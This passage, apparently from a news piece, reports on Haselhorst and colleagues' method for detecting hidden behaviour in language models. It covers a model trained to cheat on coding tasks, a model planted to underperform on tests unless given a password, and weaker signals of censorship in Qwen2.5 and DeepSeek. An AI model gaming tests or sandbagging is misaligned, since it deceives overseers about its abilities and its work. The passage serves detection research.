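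Haselhorst and colleagues come closest to testing the analogy, because they also applied their method to behaviour other than backdoors. One model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and the method ranked the only relevant group of prompts first. But the model's extra training had covered almost only graded tasks, so the score may reflect the subject of the training rather than the cheating. Another model, which underperformed on multiple-choice tests unless it received a password, also stood out clearly, though researchers had planted that behaviour.

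The remaining two suspect models were Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, released Chinese models that the researchers tested for censorship of politically sensitive topics. The signal was much weaker than for the planted backdoors, and for DeepSeek, no relevant group ranked in the top ten of 518. Haselhorst and colleagues can't tell whether anyone installed this behaviour on purpose. They caution that backdoors made for an experiment may be easier to find than behaviour that emerges on its own.
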